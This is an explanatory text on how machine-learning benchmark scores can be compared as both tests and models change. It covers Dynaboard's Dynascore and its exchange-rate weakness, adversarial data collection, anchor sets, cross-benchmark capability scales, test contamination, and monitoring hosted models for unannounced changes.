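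When a new round was added, older models had no scores on it. Kiela and colleagues called comparison across a changing benchmark probably the main obstacle to wider adoption of such benchmarks. They noted that machine translation researchers already accepted that scores from different years' contests could not be compared. They also advised testing models on all rounds, perhaps giving older rounds less weight, as an EWMA does with older values. But researchers can follow that advice only if they can still run the older models.

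### Storing the models themselves

Most leaderboards store scores or a model's predictions on one dataset, neither of which helps when the dataset changes. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) proposed storing the models instead, so that the platform could run any of them on demand.

Researchers submit a model with a piece of code, about ten lines for a typical sentiment model, that accepts inputs and returns predictions in a standard format. Dynaboard then runs the model in its own cloud, on the same data and the same type of hardware as every other model. It uses the same copy of the model for every test, so researchers can't report only their best results.

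Suppose an old model scored 80% on the first round of a task and a new model scores 75% on the second. These scores alone don't show which model is better. If Dynaboard runs the old model on the second round and it scores 60%, the new model is clearly better on that round.

Ma and colleagues call this backwards compatibility. They use "forwards compatibility" to mean that researchers can apply a new metric to models already submitted. Other platforms, such as CodaLab and EvalAI, already let researchers upload models, but running every stored model on each new dataset was not straightforward.

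A new dataset still changes the scores on the leaderboard. By default, a model's performance is its average over all the scoring datasets for a task. If a model scores 90% and 88% on two datasets and the organisers add a third on which it scores 45%, its average falls from 89% to about 74%, although the model has not changed. Dynaboard evaluates every stored model on the third dataset, so the new averages can be compared with each other, but not with averages from before the change.

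### Five kinds of metric

Dynaboard started with the same four tasks as Dynabench and tested models on both adversarial and ordinary datasets. It measured five things:

- performance, by a measure that suits the task, such as accuracy
- throughput, the number of examples a model processes per second
- memory, the average number of gigabytes it uses while running
- fairness, how often its predictions stay the same when someone's gender or a name associated with an ethnic group changes
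- robustness, how often its predictions stay the same after typing errors or small changes of wording

The last two measures reward consistent predictions, even incorrect ones, so a classifier that gives the same answer to every input scores 100 on both. Automatic word changes can also produce bad test items. Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) gives the example of "this cat is his", which becomes "this cat is her" if a program always replaces "his" with "her". Ma and colleagues warn that a high fairness score does not show that a model is fair, but they prefer an imperfect measure to none.

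### How the Dynascore works

Dynaboard ranks models by combining the five measures into one number, the Dynascore. It can't add gigabytes to percentage points, so it first estimates an exchange rate between them. The idea comes from economics, where the marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one good a person would give up for a little more of another and still be equally satisfied.

Every measure first has to be something that people want more of. Dynaboard therefore converts memory used into memory saved by subtracting it from 16 GB. It then sorts the n models on the leaderboard by performance and compares each model with the next one down. For a metric M, the slope between neighbours i and i + 1 is

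|M_i − M_(i+1)| / |perf_i − perf_(i+1)|

The average of these n − 1 slopes is the exchange rate, which Ma and colleagues call the average marginal rate of substitution, or AMRS. If the AMRS for memory is 0.5 GB per point of performance, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. Dividing a metric by its AMRS converts it into points of performance, and the Dynascore is a weighted sum of the results:

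Dynascore = Σ w_M × M / AMRS_M

Performance is already in the right units, so its AMRS is 1. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other four metrics get one eighth each. Equal weights for all five would favour useless models that are fast and small.

The absolute value in the slope relies on a questionable assumption. If one model is two points better than its neighbour but needs 4 GB more memory, the slope of 2 GB per point describes a real trade-off. If the better model instead needs 4 GB less, there is no trade-off, but the formula still gives a slope of 2. In such cases, Ma and colleagues assume that the gain in performance would normally have required as much extra memory as the better model saved. The AMRS therefore partly measures how widely the models differ, not what anyone would give up for better performance. Ma and colleagues describe it as a starting point that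 users can adjust.

Dynaboard users compare old and new models by changing the weight given to each metric. When Ma and colleagues spread the weight over accuracy, throughput and memory on the sentiment leaderboard, FastText, a small and fast model, rose from last place to third. It overtook T5, which was 20 points more accurate but used far more memory.

### How a weak model can change the winner

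Because the exchange rate depends on every model on the leaderboard, adding a model can change how the others rank. Suppose a leaderboard has three models and two metrics, performance and memory saved, each with a weight of one half.

| Model | Performance | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8 GB |
| B | 78 | 12 GB |
| C | 70 | 14 GB |

The slope between A and B is 4/2 = 2, and the slope between B and C is 2/8 = 0.25. Their average is 1.125 GB per point, so the scores of the top two are

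- A: 80/2 + (8/1.125)/2 = 43.6
- B: 78/2 + (12/1.125)/2 = 44.3

B wins, because its extra 4 GB of saved memory is worth about 3.6 points and it is only 2 points behind on performance.

Now somebody uploads model D, with a performance of 69.5 and 9 GB saved. D is worse than B on both measures, so nobody who could have B would want it. But it is only half a point behind C and saves 5 GB less, which adds a slope of 5/0.5 = 10. The average rises to 4.08 GB per point, and the scores become

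- A: 80/2 + (8/4.08)/2 = 41.0
- B: 78/2 + (12/4.08)/2 = 40.5

A now wins, although neither A nor B has changed. B's 4 GB memory advantage is worth only about 1 point at the new exchange rate. To restore the old rate, a user would have to raise the weight on memory from 50% to about 78%.

Pairs of models with nearly equal performance have the most influence on the exchange rate, because the slope is calculated by dividing by their performance gap. Dynaboard ignores gaps below 0.0001, but two models that differ by 0.001 points and 1 GB still produce a slope of 1,000. A developer could exploit this by uploading a poor model just to change the exchange rate.

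Ma and colleagues warn that a Dynascore is meaningful only relative to the other models on the same leaderboard. They ask anyone reporting one to include at least the dataset, the weights and the time. Even with those details, a Dynascore from 2021 is not a historical baseline for one from 2022, because the exchange rates may have changed. To find out whether a model has got worse, a researcher should compare its results on the individual metrics, using the same datasets and hardware, because those results don't depend on what other people have uploaded.

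### The first leaderboards

The 2021 results show how the score worked on real data, but they are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have since replaced the ones on the leaderboards. The table gives the results for language inference, where performance is measured by F1 score.

| Model | Performance | Examples per second | Memory used (GB) | Fairness | Robustness | Dynascore |
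|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 69.5 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 92.0 | 75.7 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa | 69.1 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 90.9 | 74.8 | 38.6 |
| ALBERT | 67.3 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 89.9 | 74.1 | 37.7 |
| T5 | 67.2 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 91.9 | 73.5 | 37.5 |
| BERT | 64.8 | 9.4 | 4.1 | 92.1 | 66.4 | 36.4 |
| Majority class | 32.4 | 77.3 | 1.2 | 100 | 100 | 22.8 |
| FastText | 31.3 | 73.9 | 2.2 | 83.2 | 69.1 | 21.1 |

DeBERTa came first on all four tasks. T5 did worse than it had on SuperGLUE, a conventional leaderboard, because it was slow and used a lot of memory. On the sentiment and question-answering tasks, the leading models were also the most accurate, so the extra metrics barely changed the top of the ranking.

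The inference leaderboard has the same weakness as the example with model D. ALBERT and T5 differed by only 0.13 points in performance but by more than 8 GB in memory, a slope of about 65 GB per point. This pair accounts for about 90% of the sum of the six memory slopes and raises the exchange rate to about 12 GB per point. Without T5, the rate would be about 1 GB per point, so saved memory would count more than ten times as much. DeBERTa would still come first, but its lead over RoBERTa would shrink from 0.2 points to less than 0.1.

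The exchange rates also differ between tasks. DeBERTa's performance was higher on hate speech than on sentiment (81.3 against 76.1), but its Dynascore was much lower (48.3 against 71.3). Ma and colleagues therefore advise against comparing Dynascores across tasks.

### Does adversarial data make models better?

Dynabench's designers hoped for a cycle in which people find a model's weaknesses, developers train on the new examples, and the next model is harder to fool. But examples that test a model well are not necessarily good training data.

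In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool the model ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. They then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions about the same passages.

Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, for example, got 6 to 10 percentage points more answers exactly right on three of them. But the models usually did worse on 12 datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions instead, by more than 10 points on six of them. On biomedical questions, it got 35.1% exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

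The workers' incentives changed the mix of questions. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers who wanted a bonus avoided them. In data-stream terms, targeting BERT shifted P(X), and the resulting training data contained too few of the easy questions that people often ask. Mixing in the original training data reduced this disadvantage. Including workers' failed attempts to fool the model also gave better results than using only the successful ones.

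That study covered a single round. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) covered 20 rounds of an inference task based on ten paragraphs. One group of workers wrote examples without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 examples per round. The final test used about 1,000 examples that experts wrote about the same paragraphs without trying to fool any model.

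Ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on adversarial examples aimed at the updated target model was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People were 93.2% accurate. The adversarial examples were more varied and contained fewer accidental clues to the answer, but each cost about twice as much to collect.

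Part of the advantage was specific to the type of model that the workers had tried to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained a newer model on the same data, it reached 85.8% accuracy with the adversarial examples and 83.1% with the ordinary ones, so the adversarial examples led to about 16% fewer errors. On two test sets unrelated to the ten paragraphs, all the training methods gave similar results. *Models in the Loop* (2021), a later question-answering study, also reports better performance from adversarial than from ordinary data. The evidence therefore supports using adversarial training, particularly over many rounds, to make a model more reliable on material like its training data, but gives much less reason to expect better performance on different material.

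There is also a theoretical reason why progress could stop. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) assume that people find all of a model's errors in each round and add them to the training mixture, and that each new model has an error of at most ε on that mixture. Three models then vote on each answer. If ε were 0, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any example and the vote would always be right.

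When ε is small but positive, the models can make a few of the same mistakes. The first model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of examples. Those errors make up half of the second model's training mixture, so the second model can get at most a fraction 2ε of them wrong, and both models are wrong on at most 2ε² of all examples. The same argument gives limits of 3ε² and 6ε² for the other two pairs. The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, so it is wrong on at most 11ε² of examples. For ε = 1%, that is 0.11%, well below the first model's limit of 1%.

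Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds may not reduce the error below the order of ε². As the mixture grows, each earlier set of errors becomes a smaller part of it, so a new model can do badly on one of those sets and still have a low average error, a form of catastrophic forgetting. A more complicated design, which runs several such processes and combines their models, can reduce the error to the order of ε³.

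Wrong labels make the problem worse. If a model disagrees with the labels only on the 2% of examples that are mislabelled, every "error" people find will be a mislabelled example, and the next model will train on those wrong labels. Checking the labels, as Dynabench does, reduces this risk but can't settle cases where people disagree.

These limits describe the worst case. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, adversarial data became more useful than ordinary data only after the fourth round, so stopping after three would have missed most of its benefit.

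### What rerunning old models reveals about drift

Dynaboard can run an old model on new data, which is its most useful feature for studying drift. Testing an old and a new model on the same recent data separates the effect of an outdated model from a change in how hard the data are to predict.

The bank could apply the same idea by keeping every past classifier able to run. Suppose its December classifier catches 62% of frauds in January but only 50% in March, while a similar classifier trained on newer payments catches 57% in March. Retraining would recover the 7 points of the 12-point fall that are due to staleness. The other 5 points reflect frauds that have become harder to catch. To run the December classifier in March, the bank would need the classifier, its software and the code that calculates its inputs.

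This calculation is harder on a public leaderboard, because newer models usually differ in size and design as well as in the date of their training data. A new model may score higher because it is larger, even if the old one has not become stale.

Adversarial rounds are also a poor sample of future data. People choose the examples because current models fail on them, so a low score on a new round does not show that ordinary language has changed. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT had no exactly correct answers on the questions that had fooled it, which follows from how the researchers selected them. RoBERTa and ELECTRA scored 7 to 8% on those questions, compared with about 33% on the study's ordinary questions, although nothing about the world had changed between the two sets. If the bank asked its investigators to invent frauds that its classifier would miss, it would learn about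 the classifier's weaknesses but not about next month's error rate.

Kiela and colleagues suggested that researchers could use Dynabench to study how word meanings change over time. That would require collecting dated examples of ordinary language, because the adversarial rounds mix any such change with the workers' attempts to fool the models.

Dynaboard also doesn't detect drift. It runs tests when somebody adds a model, dataset or metric, not when new data arrive from users. It has no reference window or rule for deciding when a fall in accuracy is too large to be due to chance. The bank would therefore also need a drift detector.

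### The platform since 2021

In September 2021, Facebook AI (2021) described a version in which other researchers could set up their own tasks. Each task's owner chose its datasets and metrics, and anyone could upload models. *Dynatask* (2022) describes the software for creating these tasks.

Facebook later handed the platform to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its tests of machine-learning hardware. Facebook Research's *Dynabench* code page now directs contributors to MLCommons. When it took over, MLCommons reported more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples. It gave 2018 as the launch date, but Meta's announcement is from September 2020.

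MLCommons has since combined Dynabench with DataPerf, a set of competitions about the quality of training and test data. MLCommons said the joint working group would continue to host challenges from both projects. According to its *Data-centric ML* page, Dynabench still powers the group's benchmarking. The tasks listed on its *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* page include finding a funding model and deciding how to manage Dynabench as a product, which suggests that Dynabench's long-term support is not yet secure. Hosting data competitions also differs from rerunning language models from 2021, so the group's work is not evidence that the original leaderboards still operate.

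Backwards compatibility lasts only as long as somebody maintains the computers and software that run the old models. CodaLab, one of the platforms Ma and colleagues compared with Dynaboard, stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026, according to *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server* (Letournel, 2026). Organisers can move their competitions to its successor, Codabench. If a company offers a model only through its own service, a benchmark's operators can't store a copy and must rely on the company to keep the old version available.

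Changing a test while keeping its results comparable remains difficult. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) lists this as a challenge for future tests of robots and other systems that act in physical or simulated environments. When old models can no longer run, researchers need another way to link old and new scores, such as an anchor set.

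## How can scores be compared over time when models and tests both change?

A benchmark score can change because the model, the test, or the world has changed. The test changes when somebody replaces questions or runs the same questions differently. Changes in the world can make once-correct answers wrong. In data-stream terms, new questions change P(X), and outdated answers reflect a change in P(Y|X).

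Outdated answer keys can hide real progress. Suppose 10 of a test's 100 questions ask who holds a public office, and all ten officeholders have changed since the key was written. A new model that correctly names the current officeholders might score 68 with the old key but 78 with a corrected one. The organisers can prevent this by correcting the key or adding a date to each question.

Differences in how people run a test are harder to spot. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores from supposedly identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers found conflicting scores for the same Llama model on the same test and eventually traced them to different testing software. IBM Research also reports that model providers disclose settings such as temperature, which controls how random outputs are, less than 25% of the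 time.

### Two models and two tests

Consider an old and a new model that have both taken an old and a new test.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 62 |
| New model | 78 | 71 |

If each model had taken only the test of its own time, the published scores would be 70 and 71, and the new model would look barely better. In fact it gained 8 points on the old test and 9 on the new one. The new test is harder by 7 or 8 points, which almost cancels the gain:

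71 − 70 = (78 − 70) + (71 − 78) = 8 − 7

71 − 70 = (71 − 62) + (62 − 70) = 9 − 8

The two gains measure slightly different things, since one is calculated on the old questions and the other on the new ones. The difference between them is not meaningful here, because each score would have a standard error of about 2 points on a 500-question test.

Testing the old and new models on both the old and new tests would give four scores, but three are enough to measure the new model's gain. Rerunning the old model on the new test, as Dynaboard does, supplies one missing score, and running the new model on the old test supplies the other. However, the old model may no longer be available, and the new model's score on the old test may be unreliable if it saw that test during training.

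Rerunning also helps when the questions stay the same but the software changes. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits it uses for a programming test, and scores rose significantly. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the group then re-evaluated key models and now shows only results from the upgraded version by default.

### Keeping some questions the same

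With an anchor set, a group of questions kept from the old test, organisers can compare models without rerunning the old one. Suppose the new test contains 100 anchors and 400 new questions. The new model answers 78 of the anchors and 277 of the new questions correctly, which is 71% overall. If the organisers kept the old model's answers, they can look up its score on the same anchors. If the old model got 70 right, the new model has gained 8 points. The new questions are also harder for the new model, which scores about 9 points lower on them than on the anchors.

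A small anchor set gives a rough estimate of the gain. If only the new model is right on 14 of 100 anchors and only the old one on 6, the gain of 8 points has a standard error of about √(14 + 6), or 4.5 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 0 to 17 points. With 400 anchors and the same rates of disagreement, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

The anchors also have to resemble the rest of the test. If the organisers keep only easy questions, both models will get nearly all of them right, and the anchors will show no gain.

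### Linking tests through shared models

When tests have no questions in common, researchers can link them through models that took more than one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

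If nobody had run the old model on the new test in the earlier example, its score of 62% could still be estimated, because the new model took both tests. If both slopes are 1 and the old test has difficulty 0, the old-test scores of 70% and 78% give the old and new models capabilities of 0.85 and 1.27. The new model's 71% on the new test then gives that test a difficulty of 0.37. With these values, the formula predicts that the old model would score 61.7% on the new test, very close to the actual 62%. If no model had taken both tests, every possible difficulty for the new test would fit the scores of 70% and 71% equally well.

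Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit all the scores, using least squares with a small penalty on large values. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because those provide few links between benchmarks. The data determine only relative positions on the scale, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

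On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A test stops being useful when scores get high because the same gain in capability raises them less. On a test with a slope of 1, a gain of one unit, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

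Other data suggest that the scale measures something real. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

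They also looked for changes in the speed of progress. The best-fitting break came in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. However, data on time horizons suggest a similar acceleration in 2024.

The main weakness is that one number cannot describe every skill. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark but worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If an old benchmark tests programming and its replacement tests vision, the link between them partly reflects which companies' models were tested on both. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its influence on the results, even though the questions would be the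 same. Very hard new benchmarks may look harder than they are, because few models have scored well on them yet.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a different numerical scale. In one set of results, GPT-5.4 scores 156 (with an interval of 154 to 164), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 147 (144 to 153) and Claude Opus 4.1 scores 144 (142 to 150). The index therefore places GPT-5.4 above both Claude models but cannot reliably rank those two.

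### How fixed tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version to remove faulty ones. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks and leaked answers as the two reasons.

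OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that named the function differently would fail. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole test, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score above 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%.

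Some models' training data included information about the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included the software version in which the project had introduced an option that the hidden tests required. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the test, about as much as the top score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got each to reproduce details of some tasks or solutions. This shows that all three had been trained on part of the test, but it does not show how much that raised their scores.

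OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A later audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. This is possible partly because some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

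An anchor set can leak in the same way, and the risk grows over time because its questions have to stay the same for years. Suppose 20 of the 100 anchors leak into the new model's training data, and it answers all of them correctly. Its anchor score rises from 78 to about 82, so its gain over the old model looks like 12 points instead of 8. The organisers would also overestimate how much harder the new questions are. Linking benchmarks through shared models has the same problem, because leaked answers raise a model's estimated capability.

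Keeping test questions secret slows leakage, but testing a model that runs on a company's servers requires sending the questions to that company. MLCommons, which also runs Dynabench, combines secrecy with replacement in AILuminate, a safety test with 24,000 prompts. It keeps prompts private, holds others in reserve, and plans to retire a prompt when statistics show that it no longer distinguishes well between models. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmark quality, which rated 26 benchmarks on how long they would stay useful. The median rating was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate's was 75.

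Before organisers retire old anchors, they need to link them to their replacements, which they can do by running several models on both sets. They can also check for leakage by comparing a new model's gain over an old one on the anchors with its gain on unpublished questions of the same kind. If the gain is much larger on the anchors, they have probably leaked.

### Tests that keep changing

LiveBench continually replaces its questions instead of protecting a fixed set. It draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and scores answers automatically against known solutions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, reports that about one-sixth of the questions change each month, so the whole test is replaced in roughly six months. The paper's analysis covers 58 models on LiveBench tasks in seven categories. According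 to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page, the organisers delay publishing the newest questions.

This schedule creates a temporary anchor set. If each release drops the oldest questions first, releases one month apart share five-sixths of their questions, but releases six months apart share none. To compare scores across six months, a researcher has to rerun a model or chain together six monthly comparisons. If the monthly errors are independent and equally large, the chained comparison's error is about 2.4 times that of one monthly comparison. Epoch AI points out that each release has a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so models tested on the same release are directly comparable.

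*LiveBench* (2024) says that its questions become harder over time. An unchanged model's score should therefore fall with each release of the benchmark, so a developer whose successive models all score 70 may still be making progress.

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and keeps the old ones, but it records each problem's publication date so that researchers can limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ended. In *LiveCodeBench* (2024), a DeepSeek model did considerably worse on problems published after its release in September 2023, as did GPT-4o on problems published after its training cutoff in November 2023. One explanation is that the models had seen the earlier problems. Harder problems could also lower scores, but they would not easily explain why each model's scores fell after its own release or cutoff date.

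The dates protect a test only if its maintainers keep adding new problems. *USA*, a September 2026 paper on training language agents, used the sixth version of LiveCodeBench, whose 1,055 problems run from May 2023 to April 2025. This version has no unseen problems for a model whose training data extend past April 2025. Scores are also close to the maximum. The *LiveCodeBench* page on There's AI For That lists 83.3% for DeepSeek 3.2 in December 2025 and 93.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The difference measures progress only if both models were tested on problems from the same period.

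A test about future events avoids leaked answers because nobody knows the answers yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatically generated and regularly updated set of 1,000 forecasting questions. Every question concerns an event whose outcome is unknown when a model submits its forecast. Many come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Experts and members of the public also answered a random sample of 200 questions, which gives a human baseline for the same events.

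Forecasting tests have a form of label delay, since nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. The difficulty of the questions also varies with the news. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Even a forecaster who always gives the exact probability has an average error of 0.09 on events with a 90% chance of happening, and 0.25 on events with a 50% chance. A model's error could therefore nearly triple without any decline in its skill, so it can only be compared fairly with other models or people answering the same questions.

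Old forecasting tests also cannot fairly measure a new model, because it may have learned the outcomes in training. The score of 78 in the two-by-two table would then be unusable, and researchers would have to run the old model on new questions. Relevance is another difficulty. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes the leading forecasting tests for including questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, which may be a poor measure of how well a model makes forecasts that matter to users.

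### When harder questions stop helping

Dynabench refreshes its tests with examples that current models get wrong. Shirali and colleagues show that if each new model has an error of at most ε on its training mixture, three rounds of this process can reduce the error of the models' combined vote to the order of ε².

Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of rounds can guarantee an error below ε²/8. For any number of rounds from three upwards, any proportions for mixing the data and any weights for the votes, there is a data distribution on which a sequence of models can satisfy all the assumptions and still leave the vote wrong on at least ε²/8 of examples. For ε = 1%, that is about 0.001%, while three rounds guarantee an error of at most 0.11%. More rounds might reduce the error within that range.

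The more complicated design takes nine rounds of data collection and reaches an error of order ε³. A lower bound of ε³/2 means that this error can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee for three rounds also depends on where the process starts. If the first dataset differs from the examples that people ultimately care about, the bound becomes of order

ε² + εd

where d is the largest difference between the two distributions in how often any two of the available rules disagree. With ε = 1% and d = 0.2, the second term is 20 times the first, ignoring constants. Most of the benefit therefore disappears if the original data are unrepresentative.

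Shirali and colleagues tested whether the limit matters in practice by simulating the process 100 times on a set of images and 50 times on a set of language-inference questions. They kept only examples that an initial model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The combined error never reached zero, and in the image simulations, runs that did badly early tended to stay behind.

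Random labels can become much more common when a test is updated with examples that models got wrong. Suppose a test has two classes and 2% of its labels were chosen by coin toss. Any model gets about half of these examples wrong, or 1% of the whole test. If it also makes genuine errors on 0.5% of the test, two-thirds of the failures people find will come from random labels. When the organisers mix those failures equally with the original data, examples with random labels make up about a third of the next round. Shirali and colleagues prove that this concentration can persist for a number of rounds proportional to the share of random labels divided by ε. If scores stop rising over these rounds, bad labels may be the cause, and models may still be improving on ordinary examples.

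### Hosted models that change without notice

Rerunning an old model works only if its name still refers to the same model. Many people use language models through a company's servers, and the company can change the model, its instructions or the hardware without telling them.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early attempt to measure such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its most striking result was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the fall reflected a change in GPT-4's usual answer and was little evidence of a change in mathematical skill.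 A revised version of the paper added composite numbers to the test and found a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the programming measure. It tested whether a reply would run as code exactly as written, so it penalised the June version for adding formatting marks around code that might have been correct. They concluded that the results showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability.

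The comparison also needed thousands of queries, and the two versions were openly different releases. Detecting unannounced changes requires regular tests of what is supposed to be the same model. *ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks every month, and some of them every day. Repeating benchmarks can be expensive. DailyBench, a later project, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

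*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to monitor models. The method sends only the letter "x" and examines the first token, or piece of a word, in the reply. Some services report the logarithm of the probability the model gave each of the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method averages 24 hourly readings and compares the result with the average of the previous 24. It reports a change when the difference is above a fixed limit and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for hourly tests on 100 algebra questions.

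The team monitored 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one company, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. All but three of these were in models with public weights, where users might expect the most stability. No company confirmed a change. Two declined to share details and two did not reply.

This is a drift detector that compares two adjacent windows, so it can miss cycles, as described earlier. Chauvin and colleagues mention that a company might switch to a lighter model at busy times. If it did so at the same hours every day, the two 24-hour averages would match.

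Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach reported log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that uses only the model's replies. It relies on prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by g, and only those two matter, the probability of the first token is

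σ(g/τ)

where τ is the temperature. At an exact tie, g is 0 and each token appears half the time. If a small update changes g to 0.01, the first token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.2%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so one of the two tokens almost disappears. Had g been 1 before the update, the same change would have had no visible effect at the low temperature.

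The team found such prompts by sending each random input three times and keeping those that gave different replies. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, using up to five prompts per endpoint and collecting three replies per prompt each day. When a prompt has two equally likely replies, all three replies will match a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. To avoid false alarms, the team averaged over the prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

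Eight endpoints changed, a rate of about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study, perhaps because the test is more sensitive or because it covered different and generally cheap endpoints. One change matched an entry in a company's public log about redirecting requests from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Anyone who tried to rerun the Mistral model through that endpoint after the change would have tested its replacement instead.

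These methods detect changes in a model's output but do not show whether it has become better or worse. Overall scores can miss serious faults. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude's replies and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on 16% of requests, average accuracy would fall by only about 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation on a 500-question test.

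Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that organisations using a hosted model write down the behaviour they require, test each kind of risk separately, and block any update that fails one of these tests. In exploratory trials on several model versions, targeted tests revealed declines that did not show in overall scores. For example, if 20 of a bank's 1,000 test prompts check that the model keeps card numbers secret, an update that makes it fail half of them lowers the overall score by one percentage point.
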